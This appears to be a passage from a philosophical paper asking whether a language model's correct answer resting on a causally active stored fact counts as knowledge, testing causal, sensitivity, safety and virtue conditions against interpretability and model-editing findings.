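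The deletion would need several checks. The model should still answer other questions about Lindgren. If it can't, the deletion removed more than one fact. The model should also pick her birthplace from a list no more often than the cue would predict. This check is needed because a model can hold a fact it doesn't produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that models can recognize answers to reversed questions in a multiple-choice format even when they can't generate them. People with misleading names, such as the French actor Daniel Ceccaldi, would test the method itself. With the fact deleted, the model should tend to give the answer the name suggests.

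A model retrained without Lindgren's birthplace might come to rely on her name more than the original did, so the experiment may not show how the original answered when it had both the fact and the name. A second intervention could address this by changing the finished model during a single run, much as Lindsey and colleagues exchanged Texas for California. The researchers would replace only the information about Lindgren's birthplace with that of someone born in Norway, and leave the information about her name unchanged. They would need to find separate features for the birthplace and the name, which some models may not have.

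If both methods gave the same result for most people, researchers would know what produced each answer and could finally test causal tracing against that knowledge. They could train a classifier like Saynova and colleagues' on traces from the unaltered version and check whether it predicted each person's row in the table. The classifier could no longer succeed by telling familiar people from invented ones, because all the subjects would be real and all the answers correct.

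## Whether a causally active stored fact makes an answer knowledge

Suppose researchers retrain a model without any text that gives the birthplace of the invented novelist Elin Sandmark, and the new copy no longer answers "Sweden". The original answer evidently rested on a stored fact, but it may still have been right by luck. A stored fact is only an association in the weights between a subject and an object, and training stores false associations as readily as true ones. If the training text came from a journalist who had guessed Sandmark's birthplace correctly, the model could have ended up with the same weights as if he had looked it up.

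The answer depends on the world in two stages. First, Sandmark's birth in Sweden led people to write about it, and training on what they wrote changed the weights. Later, the weights produced the answer. Causal tracing, editing and tests for heuristics all concern the second stage. Philosophers' conditions on knowledge cover both stages, so even a complete account of how the weights produce the answer could leave open whether those conditions are met.

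### The causal condition

In 1967, the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a person knows a fact only if the fact has an appropriate causal connection with her belief. In Russell's stopped clock example, the belief that it is 8:14 fails this condition because the present time plays no part in causing the belief.

To show that a model's answer meets the condition, researchers would have to follow the answer back to text that someone wrote because of the fact. They can show that the text produced the answer by retraining the model without it. Tracing and editing work on a model that is already trained, so they cannot show where an association came from.

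The condition may also be too easy to meet. Sandmark's parents lived in Sweden, which explains both why she was born there and why her name sounds Swedish. A guess from her name is therefore causally connected to her birthplace through this common cause. In *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, Barrington describes a belief with the same structure. When someone sees lightning strike nearby, the lightning causes both the thunder and their belief that thunder is coming. They can know it is coming even though the thunder doesn't cause the belief.

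A defender of the causal condition who wants to exclude the guess about Sandmark has to explain why the guess's causal connection is not appropriate. An obvious explanation is that thunder almost always follows nearby lightning, whereas people with Swedish names are sometimes born outside Sweden. But this explanation depends on reliability, which is not part of the causal condition.

Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, gives a different counterexample. A man floats in a tank, unaware of his surroundings, while scientists stimulate his brain to make him believe that he is floating in a tank and having his brain stimulated. The fact is part of the cause of his belief, but the belief isn't knowledge. Goldman himself had already dropped the requirement of a causal connection between the fact and the belief in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976), where he asks instead whether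 the process that produces the belief is reliable.

### Sensitivity

Nozick replaces the causal condition with two conditional statements. On his theory, a person S knows that p if:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe it.
4. If p were true, S would believe it.

Condition 3 is usually called sensitivity. Condition 4 also covers situations slightly different from the actual one in which p is still true, so it isn't redundant. In an example that Nozick takes from Gilbert Harman, newspapers correctly report a dictator's death and then falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. Nozick concludes that this person doesn't know, because the denials would have changed his mind. A model whose training text ended between the report and the denials would be in the same position.

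Applying condition 3 to a model requires deciding what to hold fixed. If Sandmark had been born in Norway but the model's weights were the same, the model would still answer "Sweden", whether it had memorized her birthplace or guessed from her name. So no answer about her birthplace can be sensitive if the weights have to stay fixed.

Barrington describes the same trap using a grandmother who sees her grandson running around and knows that he is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him at home and tell her he was well, so she would believe it anyway. Nozick therefore considers only situations in which she uses the same method, such as looking at him. But if her method is described more narrowly, as watching him run around, then he has to be running around even in the imagined situation where he is ill, and she can't tell the difference. The weights are the model's evidence about Sandmark,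 so they too must be allowed to change when we imagine different facts.

Researchers could therefore test sensitivity directly by training two copies of a model on texts that differ only in where Sandmark was born and checking whether the answers differ accordingly. Replacing a stored birthplace during a single run shows only that the answer follows what the model has stored. Causal tracing shows less, since the noise hides everything about the subject instead of changing one fact. Even the training experiment would not show whether biographers would have written something different if the facts had been different.

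Whether a guess from a name is sensitive depends on how we imagine the fact being different. If Sandmark had been born in Norway to Norwegian parents, she would probably have had a Norwegian name, and the model would have guessed correctly. If her Swedish mother had given birth during a week in Oslo, she would have had the same name, and the model would have guessed wrong. Nozick's condition concerns the situations that differ least from the actual one. A week in Oslo is a smaller change than a different family, so the guess is probably not sensitive.

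This way of choosing situations can give odd results. In one of Barrington's examples, a nuclear bomb destroys an entire country, and an official concludes that his friend Frank, who was there, is dead. Unknown to anyone, a person could survive this bomb by standing on his head in tin foil, with a mouthful of tomato juice, humming the birthday song. The smallest change that saves Frank has him do this, and the official would still believe he was dead. The belief is therefore insensitive, even though the official surely knows that Frank died. So failing the condition is some evidence that a belief isn't knowledge, but it doesn't prove it.

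### When the fact and the name are both enough

A belief can have two causes, each sufficient, or a back-up cause that would have produced it if the first had not. Nozick points out that such a belief can meet the causal condition and still fail condition 3. If the model has stored Sandmark's birthplace and also responds to her name, its answer may be a belief of this kind.

Deleting the stored birthplace would show whether the name alone is enough for the model to answer "Sweden". Condition 3 instead concerns a case in which Sandmark was born elsewhere. If she had been born in Norway, the model would probably have stored "Norway" rather than no birthplace.

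The difference can change the conclusion. Suppose Norway leads Sweden by 1 point when the model has neither a stored birthplace nor a name cue, and a stored birthplace adds 3 points to the country it names. The table shows Sweden's lead over Norway for three strengths of the name cue.

| Points the name adds to Sweden | Sweden stored | Nothing stored | Norway stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 | −4 |
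| 2 | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

When the name adds 2 points, the model still answers "Sweden" after researchers delete the fact, because the name alone is enough. But the answer is sensitive to the training text, since the model would have answered "Norway" if the text had given "Norway" instead. When the name adds 5 points, the model answers "Sweden" whichever country the text gives. Replacing a fact is therefore a better test of sensitivity than deleting it.

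Redundant paths through the network raise the same issue only if they carry different information. Changing the stored birthplace would affect both paths if both read it, but would not affect a second path that reads only the name.

*Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* presents a later theory of this type, in which a true belief is knowledge if it rests on reasons that would not exist if the belief were false. Sandmark's stored birthplace could be such a reason, but her name could not, because she might have had the same name wherever she was born. An answer that combines the two is harder to classify.

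### Safety and reliability

A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. Roughly, this means that it is true in nearly all situations similar to the actual one where the person forms it in the same way. Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard have both defended versions of this condition. Safety ignores far-fetched situations, whereas sensitivity depends on what the person would believe if the belief were false, however far-fetched that situation is.

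Barrington is certain that Socrates was not thinking about the new PlayStation when he drank the hemlock. Barrington would believe this even if it were false, so the belief is insensitive. But it is safe, because no possible world close to the actual one includes an ancient Athenian thinking about game consoles. If asked whether Socrates was thinking about the PlayStation, a model could answer correctly from what it has stored about ancient Greece and consoles, with no record of his last thoughts. If safety is the right condition for knowledge, a model's answer can be knowledge even when the model has not stored that particular fact.

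Whether a guess based on a name is safe depends on which beliefs count as close. If Sandmark's parents never left Sweden, she could hardly have been born anywhere else, so the belief that she was born there is safe when considered alone. But the model would also guess Sweden for other people with Swedish-sounding names, and some of those guesses would be wrong. Some defenders of safety count those guesses as close too. Otherwise, a lucky guess at a mathematical truth would be safe, since mathematical truths could not have been false.

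Whether someone knows something can also depend on their surroundings. Nozick discusses a case in which Henry, driving through the countryside, sees a barn and recognizes it as one. Normally he would know that it is a barn. But if the region is full of papier-mâché copies that he couldn't tell from real barns, it seems that he doesn't know, even when he happens to be looking at a real one. The reliability of guesses from names also depends on the setting. A rule that links Swedish names with Sweden works well for people in a Swedish encyclopedia but badly for people in Minnesota, where many families have Swedish ancestors. The same weights could therefore produce an answer that is reliable in only one of these settings.

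Tests for heuristics bear on safety more directly than tracing or editing does. Rephrasing questions exposes guesswork, and asking about people with misleading names shows how often a rule fails. Editing mainly shows that stability is not enough for safety, since the falsehoods that Meng and colleagues inserted into GPT-2 XL usually survived rephrasing.

### Credit for the right answer

Virtue theories of knowledge address luck differently, by requiring that a person reach the truth because of an intellectual virtue or ability. Fierro and colleagues explain the idea with an example from Linda Zagzebski. A judge follows an impeccable procedure but finds an innocent man guilty on fabricated evidence. By chance, someone has secretly swapped the accused with the real killer, so the judge sentences the right man because of the swap and not because the judge acted well.

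Fierro and colleagues define this kind of knowledge in a language model as a true belief whose cause is "motivated only by truthfulness". It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have such a motive, but they suggest more concrete ways to test for it. Researchers might be able to distinguish the mechanisms of recall from those of guessing, and count only recalled answers as virtuous. They see a first step in Biran and colleagues' study of two-step questions, which discarded questions that a model could answer when an essential part was missing.

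PRISM, a method from Saynova and colleagues, is a more developed attempt to draw the same distinction, since a classifier trained on its categories could often tell exact recall from heuristic recall. But recall meets at most half of the virtue condition. A model that accurately recalls a journalist's lucky guess is like the judge, because it did its own part correctly and the answer was still right by accident.

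Fierro and colleagues also suggest a way to address this problem. Researchers could trace an answer to the training text that supports it and use a probe to check whether the model distinguishes reliable from unreliable text. The model would deserve credit for the answer only if it also used that distinction when learning or answering, which a probe alone cannot show.

### Five definitions and a survey

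The virtue definition is one of five that Fierro and colleagues adapt to language models. They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Respondents rated each definition from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the table, "disagreed" means a rating of 1 or 2 and "agreed" means 4 or 5.

| Definition | What a model would need | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
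|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | High confidence in the fact and in everything that follows from it, with no conflicting beliefs | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | High confidence, plus a justification such as sound reasoning or an identifiable source | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as a basic state | The fact is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
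| Virtue | A belief that the model reached by aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Prediction | A belief that leads to other correct and relevant beliefs | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The virtue definition was the most popular among philosophers and tied for first among computer scientists. This gives some support to the idea that the source of an answer matters as well as its accuracy. But the groups had only about 53 and 38 people, so small differences mean little. The survey's description of knowledge as true belief also omitted the consistency requirement, which may have made that definition look more lenient than the one in the table.

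The options did not include the causal condition, sensitivity or safety. Fierro and colleagues cite Nozick for the view that knowledge is justified true belief, but Nozick accepts Gettier's objection to that view and proposes sensitivity instead.

The two groups disagreed more about the models themselves. 54% of philosophers said language models don't know anything now and 11% said they do, while computer scientists were almost evenly split (31% no, 34% yes). 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists said models could know something in theory. Relatively few in either group denied that nonhuman entities in general can know things (22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists).

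In an example from the same paper, Llama-3-8B-Instruct said that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that platypuses lay eggs and mammals don't. The last two claims together imply that platypuses are not mammals. The model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals under the strict true-belief definition, but it does under the prediction definition, because the belief that mammals don't lay eggs is right in most cases. The answer may well have rested on a stored fact, but that would not settle whether the model knows that platypuses are mammals.

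### Tacit knowledge

People also use "knowledge" in a less demanding sense, as when they say that a speaker knows a rule of grammar she follows but couldn't state. The philosopher Martin Davies intended his 1990 account of this tacit knowledge to cover neural networks. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies his account to language models.

Tacit knowledge lies between two other relations to a rule. A system has explicit knowledge if it looks the rule up in something like a database. It merely conforms to the rule if its behavior matches. Conformity is a very weak relation. A network that tells cats from dogs might conform to a rule about pointy and floppy ears and also to one about the shape of pupils, if the two rules agree on every picture. Davies sets three constraints on tacit knowledge:

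- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs represent something. The sentences that a language model reads and writes meet this constraint.
- Causal systematicity: when several pairs of inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, a common mechanism produces all of them. For example, every answer about where the Eiffel Tower is would depend on the same mechanism.
- Syntactic structure: the inputs that belong together share a physical property that sets this mechanism in motion.

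Davies thought that networks with distributed representations could not meet the last constraint. Such a network might represent "coffee" by slightly different patterns of activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs would have no pattern in common. Budding proposes a weaker constraint, under which similar inputs only have to lie close together in the model's vector space. She attributes this closeness to the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors.

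The embedding layer can explain only part of this, because a token's first vector doesn't depend on the words around it, as Beckmann and Queloz point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Later layers have to link "the colored bridge in SF" to the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz describe better evidence that models can do this. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the bridge under many descriptions, in different languages and in images. When they greatly strengthened the feature, the model described itself as the bridge.

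For causal systematicity, Budding relies on the ROME edits by Meng and colleagues. If a model had memorized each sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately, changing its response to one sentence would not affect its responses to the others. The edits also worked on rephrased prompts and had few side effects on other subjects, which Budding calls compelling but preliminary evidence of a common mechanism.

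The evidence is weaker than it looks. In a left-to-right model, the hidden state at the end of "Eiffel Tower" is identical in every prompt that begins with that name, so an edit at this position will affect all such prompts, whatever the model had stored before. ROME can also insert answers that a model didn't have, so the edit may have created the common mechanism. A better test would be to remove a fact using one phrasing and check whether the model also fails on other phrasings, multiple-choice questions, and questions that describe the subject without naming it.

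Hase and colleagues found that tracing doesn't predict where edits work best. Budding treats this as a reason to doubt that tracing can locate the common mechanism, and suggests that the mechanism may be spread over several layers. This is a fair reply about location, since Davies's constraints don't require a single layer. But the finding also weakens her main evidence. If edits can succeed almost anywhere by overriding what other layers supply, their success is weak evidence about the mechanism the model used before the edit.

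Redundant paths are compatible with a common mechanism if every phrasing uses the same set of paths, or if the paths all draw on the same weights. They would be a problem if the model answered one phrasing from a copy of the fact in its early layers and another from a separate copy in its later layers, because its answers would then have no common cause. Hochman and colleagues found alternative paths for individual prompts but didn't compare phrasings in this way. Tracing reportedly places the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location at different layers for different wordings. This is a bigger problem for Budding's argument, though tracing does not show which weights hold a fact.

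A model that meets all three constraints on tacit knowledge could still be wrong, or right only by luck. A rule that links Swedish-sounding names with Sweden could meet the constraints, because one mechanism would produce the answer for every such name. So could a false claim that the model repeats in every phrasing. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense. She mentions the common objections that a system may follow a rule without having the concepts needed to state it, and that tacit states tend to work only in particular circumstances, whereas a belief can serve many purposes.

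### Understanding and parallel mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz ask a related question about understanding, which they take to be a grasp of connections, and they distinguish three levels of it. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects things in ways that match the facts, for example by linking Michael Jordan with basketball. It has principled understanding if it finds a rule that unifies many facts, as a small network did when it learned to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock and stopped relying on memorized sums.

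Stored facts belong to the middle level. Beckmann and Queloz describe how an MLP module could supply one, by turning a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge into features such as "in San Francisco" and "opened in 1937". They also hold that understanding requires connections that exist in the world, so a link counts as understanding only if it is true. A module could link the bridge to Los Angeles in the same way, so inspecting the module cannot establish whether the link is true.

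They argue that models contain a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, from word-for-word memorization to general rules. In Claude, for instance, the subject and the relation in a factual prompt contribute separately to the answer, as Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia. In studies of logical arguments, researchers found a circuit that handled the logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the content of the sentences could override it. The models were less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd.

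Beckmann and Queloz also cite a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues that sorted a model's weights by how much small changes to them affect its average performance. Weights used for only a few inputs have little effect on that average. Removing the weights with small effects suppressed recitation and answering from memory, but largely preserved logical reasoning and answering from a supplied text. This result is expected if many factual answers depend on weights specialized for a few facts. A rule for guessing birthplaces from names applies to many people, so it might survive such a removal better than memorized birthplaces do. If so, the model should start giving the answers that misleading names suggest.

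People also rely on shortcuts, and we don't conclude that they know nothing. According to Beckmann and Queloz, people differ from models in being able to notice a shortcut, override it and look for simpler explanations that cover more cases. That difference is a reason to be cautious about trusting a model that mixes heuristics with other mechanisms, but it doesn't show that every answer partly caused by a heuristic falls short of knowledge.

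### Four cases

The conditions give different results for answers that look the same from outside. The table applies them to true answers about Sandmark. The second and third rows assume the model had no record of her birthplace until an editor added it with ROME.

| Source of the answer "Sweden" | Causal condition | Sensitivity | Safety | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her name alone | Met if a common cause is enough | Probably not met | Not met if similar names count | Credit for a good guess at most |
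| An editor who checked a birth register | Met | Met | Met | Much of the credit is the editor's |
| An editor who picked a country at random | Not met | Not met | Not met if the editor's other guesses count | Not met |
| A stored fact and her name, each sufficient | Met | Met if the fact can outweigh the name | Depends on how often such answers are wrong | Met in part |

The two editors matter most for the argument that correct answers rest on stored facts. Given the same target and settings, ROME would produce the same weights for both editors. Every trace, probe and test question would then give the same results, and the stored fact would cause the answer in the same way. Yet only one answer is a good candidate for knowledge, because the other is a lucky guess that someone wrote into a model. A causally active stored fact is therefore not enough for knowledge, however well researchers understand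 the mechanism.

The editor resembles the scientists in Nozick's tank, who could have given their subject any belief they liked. Nozick excludes the tank case with condition 4, because the man might have been in the tank without the scientists giving him the belief. Read strictly, the condition also counts against the careful editor, who might never have edited the model. That seems too harsh, since a pupil can know something that her teacher almost left out. Nozick's appeal to methods helps here, because if the method is to accept what this editor writes, the relevant situations are those in which the editor writes something about Sandmark's birthplace.

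Ordinary training raises the same issue on a larger scale. The model learns from writers who looked things up and from writers who guessed, and the resulting associations may be indistinguishable inside it.

The remaining case is a false association that the model recalls by the same mechanism as a true one. If a model that has stored only a link between Einstein and Princeton says that he was born there, the answer is false, so it isn't knowledge on any of these accounts. It is harder to say whether the same model knows that Einstein died in Princeton. If he had died during a visit to New York, he would still have lived and worked in Princeton, the link would still be in the weights, and the model would still answer "Princeton". The model's actual answer is true and rests on something specific to Einstein, but it isn't sensitive to where he died.

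An answer that looks recalled isn't necessarily reliable, either. If all of LLaMA-3's correct answers in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* shared the internal profile of its associated hallucinations, an answer with that profile would be right only about 71% of the time. Those questions were hard to guess, so the figure would be different for other questions.

### Whether the mechanism matters

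None of the conditions mentions layers or modules. Someone who follows Goldman's later work can therefore say that a fact's location is irrelevant, and that a model knows whatever it gets right through a sufficiently reliable process. The claim about location seems correct. If a model's answers about birthplaces follow the facts in all the relevant situations, it doesn't matter whether the birthplaces are stored in layer 6, layer 16, or both.

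Barrington doubts that a dependable connection to the truth is enough for knowledge. In one example, a patient chooses a medical test that overwhelming evidence has discredited over a respected one, and believes the positive result. Through an extraordinary series of coincidences, the evidence was misleading and the test is extremely accurate. The patient's belief follows the truth, but Barrington denies that he knows he has the disease, because he had every reason to distrust the test. Barrington concedes that this may not persuade people who, like Nozick, give evidence less weight. A user who has read that a certain model guesses birthplaces from names, and trusts it anyway, would be in much the same position as the patient, even if the model had memorized the answer.

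The mechanism also matters to someone who cares only about reliability. Testing a model on a thousand people measures how often it is right about similar people, but knowing the mechanism gives some basis for predicting how it will do on others. If a model guesses from names, we can predict that it will fail on people from Minnesota, even if the original test included none.

Barrington objects to Nozick that there seems to be no principled way to say which method a person used. Knowing the mechanism also helps with this problem, because researchers can examine a model's processing and group the answers that come from the same components. They would have to define the method by how the model stores and retrieves facts in general, and let the particular facts vary. If the definition included the particular facts, the weights would again be fixed and no answer would be sensitive.

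A more radical position is that models have no beliefs for these conditions to assess. One version holds that models only reproduce statistical patterns in text. Beckmann and Queloz argue against this by citing a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the positions of the pieces from its hidden states, and when they changed a piece in those states, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board. The model thus had an internal state that matched the board and guided its moves, which is part of what a belief does.

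A causally active stored fact may not be enough to make an answer knowledge. Crispin Sartwell, whom Fierro and colleagues follow in defining knowledge as true belief, argues that a belief exists only within a system of related beliefs. Llama-3's answers about platypuses are not consistent enough with each other to meet that standard, though people's beliefs sometimes conflict too.

Even if models have no beliefs, the conditions still apply to the people who use them. Someone who believes that Sandmark was born in Sweden because of a model's answer is relying on the model much as she would on a clock. On Nozick's account, whether she knows this depends on whether the model would have given a different answer if Sandmark had been born in Norway.
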